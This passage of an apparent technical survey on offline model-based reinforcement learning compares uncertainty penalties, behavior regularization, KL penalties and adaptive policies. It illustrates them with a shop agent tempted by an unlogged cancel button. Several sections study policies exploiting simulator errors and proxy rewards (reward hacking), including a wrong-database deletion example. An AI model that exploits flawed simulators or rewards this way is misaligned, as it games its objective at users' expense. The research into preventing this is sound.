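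The guarantee is similar to MOPO's. Suppose the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most α wherever it counts as known, and rewards lie between −R and R. If the simulator also has the right starting states, a policy's value in the pessimistic simulator exceeds its real value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)². With unlimited data α goes to zero, and the learned policy then falls short of the best possible one by at most

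(2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the best policy first does something unknown. At γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.95 if that happens at step 5 and 0.05 if it happens at step 300, so early gaps in the logs matter far more than late ones. If every successful cancellation of a half-shipped order starts with an unlogged click, MOReL won't find any of them. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better.

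The MOReL experiments directly tested whether policies exploited errors in the learned simulator. On three of four simulated robots, a policy trained there without safeguards improved at first, but its real performance fell after a few hundred updates. MOReL's policies improved steadily, and their value in the pessimistic simulator tracked their real value without substantially exceeding it. Performance still depended heavily on the quality of the logs. For a four-legged robot, the learned policy scored 3663 with logs from a partly trained policy and 1001 with logs of random movement.

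A graded penalty and a hard stop can rank the same plans differently. Suppose λ = 1, the threshold is 0.05 and, for simplicity, both methods use the same u. A plan with one step at u = 0.1 loses 0.1 under the graded penalty, but the hard stop rules it out. A plan with ten steps at u = 0.04 loses 0.4 under the graded penalty and nothing under the hard stop. Yu and colleagues prefer the graded penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The hard stop makes more sense if the simulator is worthless outside its data, since later values of u then come from states that could not exist.

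Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replayed simulated rollouts in the real physics program and found that errors came in short spikes, after which the learned simulator often became accurate again. They suggest penalizing uncertain steps without ending the rollout. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a graded penalty inside the known region and ends the rollout outside it. In the shop, if the simulator wrongly accepted a cancellation, the error would persist because every later page would build on it.

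### Planning for the worst plausible simulator

Pessimism can also do without an explicit u. Many different simulators fit the same logs, and a cautious policy should do well in the worst of them:

choose π to maximize min over T̂ in 𝓜 of J_T̂(π)

Here 𝓜 is the set of simulators whose predictions on the logged steps stay close to those of the best-fitting one. If the real environment belongs to 𝓜, the minimum is again a lower bound on the policy's real value. For the half-shipped order, the simulators in 𝓜 give the cancel button success rates from 50 to 100 percent. The worst of them gives 50 percent, the same value as the penalty with λ = 1. Ni and colleagues interpret uncertainty penalties in general as a softened version of this worst-case problem.

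Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned the idea into an algorithm, RAMBO, in which the policy and the simulator train against each other. The policy learns to increase its return, while the simulator learns to minimize

λ · (the policy's value in the simulator) − (log-probability of the logged transitions)

The first term makes the simulator shift probability toward next states that turn out worse for the policy than expected, and the second keeps it faithful to the logs. Rigter and colleagues set λ, the weight on the first term, to 0.0003 or to zero. With so small a weight, the logs dominate wherever there are any, and where there are none, nothing opposes the push toward bad outcomes. MOPO changes the reward for simulated events, whereas RAMBO changes the events themselves. In the shop, RAMBO would train the simulator to refuse cancellations of half-shipped orders, since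 no logged page contradicts a refusal.

By the same logic, the simulator could learn to predict a crash after every click that isn't in the logs, and then the agent could only imitate the logs. So the method depends on how much the simulator can change its predictions for unlogged clicks without making its predictions for logged ones less accurate. That is hard to predict for a large language model, which might well learn to predict that one kind of click fails and leave its other predictions unchanged.

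Training the simulator this way helped with robots. RAMBO's scores over twelve sets of logs totaled 826, compared with 694 when λ was zero for every set. For some sets, however, the best value of λ was zero.

### Benchmark results from 2020 to 2022

Most of these comparisons use D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In tests that Rigter and colleagues reported in 2022, simple imitation averaged 25 over the twelve sets of walking and running logs, MOPO 34, MOReL 64 and RAMBO 69. COMBO, which lowers the critic's estimates for imagined actions instead of measuring uncertainty, and CQL, which has no learned simulator, both averaged 64.

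In AntMaze, however, MOPO and MOReL scored zero in all six mazes and RAMBO averaged 11, while IQL, another method without a simulator, averaged 63. AntMaze gives a single reward at the end, which makes it more like the cancellation task than the running tasks are, so methods that use a simulator may also do poorly in the shop. Rigter and colleagues suspect that policies trained in a simulator move too aggressively and run into walls.

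These scores don't show that MOReL's hard stop is better than MOPO's graded penalty. Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's released code has no HALT state and uses a different negative reward from the one in the paper. The two methods also train their policies differently, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

Lu and colleagues then compared the penalties. They trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the real physics program. This tested each penalty on the behavior it is meant to discourage. For a one-legged hopping robot, the rank correlation between penalty and true error was 0.73 for MOPO's penalty, 0.75 for MOReL's and 0.79 for the standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction, which combines the networks' disagreement with their own estimates of spread. For the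 two-legged runner, the correlations were 0.58, 0.58 and 0.61. The same penalties had reached about 0.8 for the runner on logs from other policies, so for that robot they were less accurate on behavior that exploited the simulator than on ordinary new data.

The settings mattered much more than the choice among these three penalties. Yu and colleagues had mostly tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search that found best values of λ from 0.2 to 39 and rollout lengths from 5 to 47 steps, raising MOPO's average score from 34 to 65. For one set of hopping-robot logs, the search kept MOPO's original penalty but raised λ from 1 to 39, the rollout length from 5 steps to 43 and the number of networks from 7 to 12, and the score rose from 25 to 106. Long rollouts can evidently work when the penalty is heavy enough, which weakens the case for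 keeping every rollout short.

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve u. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) lists estimators based on distance to nearby logged data, approximate counts, and disagreement among the models' value estimates.

### Choosing λ without real tests

The main practical objection to pessimism is that someone has to choose λ, and the right value can't be determined from the simulator alone. The best penalized return can only fall as λ rises, so choosing the λ with the highest score would always give zero. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), for example, a larger λ lowered a legged robot's imagined reward but brought it closer to the reward under the reference dynamics. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting had the same weakness, since the best value could be found only from scores in the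 real game.

In practice, researchers have used the real environment for tuning. Yu and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the best final performance. Kidambi and colleagues also set MOReL's parameters by running policies in the real environment, though the algorithm did not train on those runs. Rigter and colleagues call limited online tuning the most common practice in the field. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work on unreported tuning evaluations, which showed that an algorithm's performance changes with the number of evaluations allowed. The published scores therefore partly reflect access to the real environment, and a developer who has only logged data should expect lower performance.

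λ can be set automatically. Lu and colleagues adjusted it during training to meet a fixed target for the size of the penalty, and used the same target for all twelve sets of logs. The average score was 49, well above the 34 they obtained with MOPO's hand-tuned values. But it was well below the 65 from the full search, and they chose the rollout length and type of penalty after studying two of the three robots in detail.

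Rigter and colleagues instead chose among three settings by checking how large and how stable the critic's estimates were during training. RAMBO's total fell only from 826 to 786. But they had included one of the three settings because it had worked well on some of the logs, so real tests had already narrowed the choice. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further with TOReL, which uses only the logs to tune methods such as MOReL, including their simulators and uncertainty estimates. This can still fail where the logs contain nothing relevant. The false gains that Bastani and colleagues found in refugee matching came from this kind of model-based evaluation.

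A more accurate u would make performance less sensitive to the choice of λ. Benechehab and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single model that predicts the parts of the next state one after another, using a separate network for each part that also takes the earlier predictions as input. Its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, and it outperformed ensembles on D4RL. They still used a limited number of real evaluations.

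Another approach is to reduce the harm from choosing the wrong level of pessimism. ARMOR maximizes the worst-case difference in performance between the new policy and a reference policy, such as the agent the shop already uses. The reference policy's difference from itself is zero, so the best policy's worst case can't be below zero. If the real shop is among the plausible simulators, the new agent will therefore do at least as well as the old one. Too much pessimism may then make the shop miss an improvement, but it won't leave the shop worse off.

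There may also be no single right λ. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of 100 policies with different degrees of pessimism and chooses among them after contact with the real task. In its experiments, pessimistic policies could do better when the task resembled the logs, and optimistic ones adapted better when the task was new. But each policy in that comparison trained for another 100,000 steps on the real task, which the shop wanted to avoid.

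A few real tests may be enough to rule out a very bad λ, but distinguishing between values that perform similarly takes many more. Suppose two values of λ produce agents with true success rates of 60 and 75 percent. The shop would need about 150 real attempts with each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

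## Staying close to logged behavior

Every penalty in the previous section depends on an estimate of where the simulator is wrong. Behavior regularization avoids estimating u by keeping the policy near actions already taken in the real environment, whose outcomes are in the logs. For the half-shipped order, the agent would use the help chat rather than the unlogged cancel button, as it would under a heavy uncertainty penalty.

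### Restricting the actions

The most direct methods restrict what the policy may do in each state. BCQ trains a model to imitate the logged actions, draws several candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and picks the one to which the critic assigns the highest value. BEAR keeps the policy to actions that are plausible under the logs but doesn't make it match how often each one appears, so a good action that appears in 5 percent of sessions can become the usual choice. TD3+BC trains the policy to maximize the critic's value minus the squared distance between its action and the logged one. That distance makes sense for motor commands, but a software agent needs a constraint based on probabilities because there is no obvious distance between a button that cancels an order and one that closes an account.

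Researchers developed these methods for training without a simulator, where the critic's overestimates of unlogged actions are the main danger. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that the critic evaluates only logged states during training, so the finished policy may still reach states that the critic has never evaluated.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

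Kumar and colleagues left the policy free and changed the critic instead. Their method, CQL, trains the critic Q to minimize

α · (E[Q(s,a)] with a from the policy − E[Q(s,a)] with a from the logs) + ½ · E[(Q(s,a) − target)²]

The states all come from the logs. The last term is ordinary critic training, in which the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first term lowers the values of actions the policy prefers and raises those of logged actions. If the critic can store a separate value for every state and action, the minimum is at

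Q(s,a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/π_log(a|s) − 1)

where π_log(a|s) is the share of logged visits to s in which the customer took a. Suppose 90 percent of customers with a half-shipped order used the chat and 10 percent asked for a phone call, while the new policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.05, the phone call loses 0.20 and the chat gains 0.02, so the policy's estimated value falls by about 0.09. A policy that copies the logs loses nothing. The average adjustment is never upward, and with a large enough α to cover sampling error, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its real value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as the chat's is here.

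*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extended this to learned simulators. It lowers the critic's values for states and actions that the policy visits in imagined rollouts, raises them for logged ones, and trains the critic on both kinds of data. The policy can therefore learn about states missing from the logs. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more often a step occurs in the rollouts than in the logs, not on how well the simulator predicts that step.

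COMBO also partly addresses the objection about choosing λ, because it chooses its setting without any real tests. It tries a few settings and keeps the one with the lowest critic values for imagined steps relative to logged ones. In its original tests, it scored highest on 9 of 12 sets of robot logs, but in the later comparison by Rigter and colleagues it only matched CQL and MOReL. Lu and colleagues note that COMBO's advantage over uncertainty penalties could come from poor uncertainty estimates, implementation details, or a limit of the penalty approach itself.

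CQL can be too pessimistic because it uses one-step updates and heavily lowers its value estimates for good but rare actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) trains the critic on several logged steps at a time, which moves the critic's estimates toward the value of the logged behavior. The method consistently outperformed one-step methods on the same robot benchmark.

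### A penalty for leaving a reference model

For language models, the usual form of behavior regularization is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π

Here y is a response and π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then maximizes

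E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

and the policy that does this best is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to control theory and points out that at β = 0 the reference model drops out altogether. For an agent that acts over many steps, the best choice at each step has the same form, but r becomes the value of the action, including later rewards and penalties.

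Suppose the reference model uses the chat 99 percent of the time and the cancel button 1 percent of the time, and the simulator assigns them values of 0.6 and 1.0. The best policy then uses the cancel button 7 percent of the time at β = 0.2, 36 percent at β = 0.1 and 97 percent at β = 0.05. The developer again has to choose β without being able to get it from the simulator.

The reference model may also not reflect the behavior in the logs. A general-purpose model may well press a cancel button when asked to cancel an order, even if no customer in the logs did so. The penalty then pulls the agent toward an action that is missing from the simulator's training data. A model trained to imitate those same logs would be a better reference for this purpose.

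### Familiar actions and familiar predictions

Suppose the shop also sells subscriptions. In one log, a customer goes from the home page to the settings page and updates an address. In another, a customer arrives at the settings page from a link in an email and changes plan. No log shows a customer going from the home page to the settings page and then changing plan.

An uncertainty penalty permits this combined route if the simulator predicts both halves well. With an imagined value of 0.9, u = 0.02 at each step and λ = 1, the route's penalized value is 0.86. A method such as BCQ or CQL also permits it if the method conditions only on the current page, because someone has taken each action from that page. But a language-model agent usually bases its choice on the whole session so far. No logged session that began on the home page included a plan change, so a constraint based on full histories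 rules the route out. A KL penalty allows the route but reduces its value. If a policy trained to imitate the logs gives the plan change a 2 percent chance after that history, choosing it every time adds a divergence of 3.9 nats, which reduces the value by 0.39 at β = 0.1.

Whether the stricter method is too cautious depends on the shop. The shop may let anyone change plan from the settings page, or it may have emailed that link only to customers whose contracts had ended and refuse everyone else. The page looks the same in both cases, so the simulator could be confident and wrong. In tests on robots, Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty penalties tracked the simulator's error more closely than they tracked distance from the logs, and could be low for states far from anything logged. A low penalty in those states is useful when the simulator has generalized correctly, but it gives no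 protection when the simulator is confidently wrong.

The reverse case requires logs that stop early. Suppose customers editing an order usually click "remove item", but a member of staff takes over whenever someone removes a third item, and the recording ends there. A constraint on actions allows the third removal because the click is common in the logs, but no log shows the page that follows. The simulator may produce a made-up page showing a full refund. A penalty with an accurate u would apply as soon as the simulator predicted a page without data to support it. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for data cut short by safety interventions, where an imitator that takes only logged actions can still end up in states outside the data.

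### Small changes with large consequences

Training code usually estimates the KL penalty one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the estimate as

β · (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

given the text so far. The cost depends on how unlikely the token was under the reference model and not on what it does. Suppose an agent has to delete a test database, and the reference model writes "production" in place of "test" once in a thousand times. A policy that always writes "production" pays 6.9 nats for that token and deletes the wrong database. Rewording a harmless 100-token explanation at 0.2 nats per token costs 20.

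Very tight limits do provide a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence adds up to d over a run in the real shop, the policy's success rate there differs from the reference model's by at most √(d/2). This bound is 10 percentage points at d = 0.02, but at d = 2 it reaches 100 and rules nothing out. A single wrong argument can add more than 2 to the divergence.

Small shifts at each step can also accumulate. If the chance of a destructive click rises from 0.1 to 2 percent per step, the divergence is only 0.04 nats per step, but over 50 steps the chance of at least one such click rises from 5 to 64 percent.

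In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) regularize the states a policy visits, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different states. They studied wrong rewards rather than wrong simulators. In one of their environments, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the original took similar actions, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

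A policy's *occupancy measure*, μ, is the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Laidlaw and colleagues maximize

J(π, proxy reward) − λ√χ²(μ_π‖μ_base)

where the χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits. It grows in proportion to that ratio, while KL grows only with its logarithm, so χ² penalizes rare behavior more heavily. If the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy, setting λ to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²) gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a bound in general.

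The table gives the median true reward in three of their environments, where higher is better. Each penalty has its best coefficient.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
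| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevent the collapse. For glucose control, only the penalty on states and actions produces a policy better than the base policy, and that policy does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

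In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case returns. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward where the base policy never goes, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

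Penalizing differences in visited states is harder inside a learned simulator. If the simulator wrongly accepts a cancellation, it shows an ordinary confirmation page, so a penalty on states alone may miss the error. Penalizing states and actions together can catch it, but only if the state shows that half the order has shipped. The method also needs an extra network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ, and that network can make mistakes on unfamiliar text.

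### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of the reward's distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards that equal the true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extremes come from the error, those policies may be no more useful than the reference model.

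The proof uses a policy that makes a very rare, very high reward more likely. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 increases average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. Applying KL to visited states doesn't remove the problem.

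If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, so an agent that scores 1 for a cancelled order and 0 otherwise is safe from it, though it can still exploit the unlogged button. An agent rewarded with simulated profit might not be safe, because one absurdly profitable sale could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

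### Whether agent recipes keep the KL term

Recent training recipes for agents differ on whether to use a KL penalty, mostly for reasons of speed and stability. *Kevin* (2025), a recipe for training a model over several turns to write code for graphics processors, reports that a KL coefficient of 0.001 made the reward level off, so it removes the penalty and limits the size of each update instead. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the penalty to let the model adapt more freely to a new output format, with comparable performance. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

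Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, also leave out the KL term. They trained a small model on 3,606 software-repair tasks and raised its success rate on the SWE-bench Verified test from 47.4 to 62.0 percent. They discarded attempts more than eight updates old and ignored tokens whose probability had more than doubled since the model wrote them. These rules keep training close to the policy that produced the data, but let the policy move any distance from the original model over many updates. The ablations don't test the KL term separately, so they don't show whether it would have helped.

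*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a light KL term when training an agent to operate everyday apps in the AppWorld benchmark. The agent has only 90 training tasks, which it repeats throughout training. Runs with and without the term learned at almost the same rate for the first half. After about step 70 of 90, the run without it lost most of its variety and its score on development tasks stalled at 81.6, while the other run rose to 87.3. Removing the term lowered the score on the main test by 7.0 points, though each variant had only one run. Pu and colleagues suggest that the term can be dropped when there are plenty of fresh tasks, but is needed when training revisits a small pool.

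Other results fit this pattern loosely. In *APO* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, removing the KL term sped up early learning but led to a later decline and worse results on general tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open model trained partly on agent tasks, kept the term and found that its best strength varied by domain, with mathematics sometimes doing best with little or none. How the code estimates the divergence also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested four common estimators with training data that lagged behind the policy. Two kept training stable, while the other two, like training without KL, did not.

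None of this shows that a KL term prevents simulator exploitation, because the agents in *Arctic-SWE* and *Explore More, Drift Less* worked with software that really executed their commands. Pu and colleagues also used very small coefficients, 0.0001 for AppWorld and 0.01 for software repair. Making a one-in-a-million action certain adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.0014 at the smaller coefficient and 0.14 at the larger. Under their reward scaling, a successful attempt scores at least 2 points more than a failed one. Such a term can preserve variety across thousands of tokens but barely discourage a single decisive click that works only in the simulator.

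### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Staying near the data can influence a policy more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on robot logs, many with deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several sets of logs for a one-legged hopping robot, the agents trained with wrong rewards outperformed both the logged behavior and a policy trained to imitate it. A few beat agents trained with the true reward. The agents trained with wrong rewards also stayed upright for longer, although none of those rewards favored that.

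Li, Misra and colleagues' explanation combines a "survival instinct" in the method with a "positive data bias" in the logs. A pessimistic method treats leaving the data as very bad, so it approximately solves the problem of maximizing the given reward without ever leaving the logged states and actions. This is the survival instinct, and they prove that several pessimistic methods have it, including MOPO and MOReL. The data bias matters because the logs determine which policies satisfy that constraint. For example, a hopping robot's recording stops when it falls, so the long recordings are mostly good ones, and the surest way to stay inside the data is to keep hopping.

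The effect disappeared when the logs lacked this bias. For example, every recording of the two-legged runner lasts 1,000 steps, however well it runs, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The reward also mattered more when the logs came from many different policies, because an agent could then stay within the data in more ways, including bad ones. So more varied data helps when the reward is right but can hurt when it is unreliable.

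This makes the benchmark scores in the previous section harder to interpret, because two thirds of the logs behind those averages came from the hopping robot and the walker. Some of the methods' apparent skill at maximizing reward may come from recordings that end when the robot falls. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, to measure how much the data contribute to its performance.

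A shop could use the effect deliberately. In a preliminary test on safety benchmarks, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the logs before training, and ordinary pessimistic methods then behaved safely on most tasks. Removing sessions that led to complaints might similarly make an agent more careful, even under a poorly written reward. But if most logged customers with half-shipped orders gave up and kept the parcel, the same effect may lead an agent to give up too, even when its reward correctly counts only cancellations as success.

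## Doing without explicit pessimism

Uncertainty penalties and behavior regularization both steer a policy away from whatever the logs don't cover. Some researchers think much of the penalties' success comes from fixing a fault in the critic, not in the simulator. Others think a policy that can detect its own mistakes needs less steering away from unfamiliar situations.

### Better simulators, worse policies

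If penalties work by offsetting the simulator's errors, a more accurate simulator should need smaller penalties and produce better policies. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case by replacing the learned simulator in MOBILE, one of the best-scoring penalty methods, with the physics program that stands in for the real robot. This simulator has no errors, so the penalty is zero everywhere. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE and for RAVL, the fix proposed in the paper, averaged over three sets of logs per robot.

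| Robot | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true physics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With a perfect simulator, MOBILE's performance fell only slightly on the runner but collapsed on the other two robots. The policy had no simulator errors to exploit, so the collapse must have had another cause.

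The cause was the short rollouts that these methods take over from MBPO. Suppose every rollout in the simulated shop starts from a logged page and lasts three clicks, and that a certain refund form is at least three clicks from any logged page. Every rollout that reaches the form ends there. The critic's estimate for the form then helps set the value of the page before it:

Q(previous page, click) ← r + γQ(refund form, next click)

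But no training step ever starts from the form, so nothing corrects the estimate on the right. If the critic values the form at 5, when no plan can earn more than 1, the previous page gets a value of about 4.95 and the click that began the rollout about 4.85. The policy then heads for the form. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*, because a rollout can reach them only on its last step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same loop in training without a simulator, where maximization picks out an overestimated action and later updates spread the error. In the shop, a developer could cap the critic at 1, which would stop the values from exploding, but the critic could still wrongly value the form at 1.

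The evidence for this explanation is good. When Sims and colleagues trained policies in a learned simulator without a penalty, the critic's value estimates passed 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulator's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and close to the true ones. They also built a small two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics and reproduced the collapse by cutting rollouts from 30 steps to 10. They fixed the collapse completely by supplying correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 percent of the states in training.

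Penalties may therefore have helped partly by accident, because they tend to be larger far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. The overlap is only partial, since the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement was 0.27 to 0.49. The argument also applies less clearly to MOReL, because Ni and colleagues note that it can use rollouts of up to 500 steps.

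RAVL drops the simulator penalty and trains several critics, usually ten, using the lowest of their estimates in every update. The estimates tend to be close for states the critics have trained on and to differ for edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate there is conservative. This is still pessimism, applied to the critic instead of the simulator. It also doesn't protect against a lenient transition. If the simulated shop wrongly accepts a cancellation and gives the reward, all ten critics train on that reward and assign the click a high value.

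The D4RL simulators are very accurate over a few steps, so the critic's errors matter relatively more. Sims and colleagues say that simulator errors and critic errors can occur together. They kept a simulator penalty on a benchmark where the policy works from images, because it improved the results.

This failure can happen only when rollouts stop before the task ends and a learned value estimates the rest. GRPO with complete attempts does neither, so it can't fail this way. Complete episodes with a critic are also mostly safe, because every page used in an update either has a next step or ends the task. A milder version can return if a developer stops attempts at a step limit and has a model guess how they would have ended. Those guesses won't explode, because they aren't used to train the model that makes them, but the agent can still learn to stop on pages that only look promising. Complete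 episodes also bring back the compounding errors that short rollouts were meant to limit.

### Policies that learn from a refusal

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, object to pessimism on different grounds. Many environments fit the same logs, and they give each environment M a probability P(M|D), where D is the logged data. The policy should then maximize its average return over all of them:

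J_Bayes(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D)

This is equivalent to a game in which one environment is drawn at the start of each episode and kept until the end. The agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The real shop has a single set of rules, so the hidden part here reflects only the agent's uncertainty about them.

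Each outcome makes some environments more plausible and others less, so the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy without memory can do far worse, however pessimistic it is. One of their examples is a room with four doors, where a picture shows which one is unlocked. If a policy without memory misreads the picture, it pushes the same locked door until time runs out, whereas a policy with memory tries another door.

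The same applies to the half-shipped order. A large enough penalty made the agent choose the help chat, which works 60 percent of the time, over the unlogged cancel button, which may work only half the time. But suppose the shop clearly announces a refusal, a refusal changes nothing, and the chat works just as well afterwards. An agent that presses the button first and falls back on the chat then succeeds at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent of the time. Even this worst case beats the chat alone, so a pessimistic agent that considered plans with a fallback would choose this one too. The penalized agent did worse here because it committed to one action in advance, which pessimism doesn't require.

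### A bandit with one arm in the logs

Ni and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability. An episode lasts 100 pulls. The first arm pays half the time, and the logs contain only pulls of that arm. Predictions from an ensemble trained on these logs differed roughly ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. If the penalty for this uncertainty is large enough, the agent always pulls the first arm, however good the second may be. Without a penalty, an agent with memory learns to try the second arm for a while and then settle on the better one.

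Suppose ten pulls are enough to tell which arm is better. If the second arm pays 80 percent of the time, the agent that tries it earns 80 on average and the pessimist earns 50. If it pays 20 percent of the time, the agent that tries it earns 2 from the trial and 45 from the remaining 90 pulls, or 47 in total. Trying the arm risks losing 3 to gain 30, so it is the better choice on average if the chance that the arm is good exceeds 1 in 11.

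The result depends heavily on the agent having 90 pulls left. An agent with one order to cancel has little time to use what it learns, unless its memory carries over to the next customer. The result also depends on what the ensemble predicts for an arm it has no data on. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, those predictions fell on both sides of 50 percent, so the agent learned in training that the arm might be good or bad. If every network had predicted 80 percent, training would not have taught the agent to abandon the arm after a string of losses.

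### Long rollouts instead of penalties

NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni and colleagues built on this idea, trains 100 networks to predict the environment. Each rollout starts from a logged history and uses one network throughout, so the policy can work out from the outcomes which version of the environment it is in. The policy's memory can span the whole episode, and NEUBAY uses no uncertainty penalty.

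Without a penalty, the main danger is that the critic overestimates values, and long rollouts reduce this error. An H-step rollout discounts the critic's final estimate, and any error in it, by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, a 5-step rollout keeps 95 percent of the error, a 64-step rollout 53 percent, and a 512-step rollout 0.6 percent. The rest of the value estimate comes from simulated rewards, so the method works only if the simulator stays accurate for the whole rollout. Long stretches of logged rewards could also reduce the critic's error without a simulator, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that it is then unclear which policy the estimate describes, because the logged actions came from a different policy.

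NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a rollout. Its threshold is the highest ensemble disagreement found in the logs, which is loose enough to allow rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. The networks also normalize their internal signals at each step, which keeps predictions from drifting to extreme values.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 sets of robot logs and obtained the best average score so far on 7, though only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. On average, it still scored below the best pessimistic method, with 80.1 against 83.6 on the D4RL walking and running logs and 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, a similar benchmark. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality sets, 5 of 7 medium-quality sets with moderately varied behavior, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality sets with narrow behavior. A shop's logs may well be narrow, since most customers do the same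 few things.

The next table shows the results of changing one part of the method at a time. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | Full method | Rollouts stop much earlier | Heavy penalty added | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 22.5 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 1.9 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
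| AntMaze | 43.2 | 32.7 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

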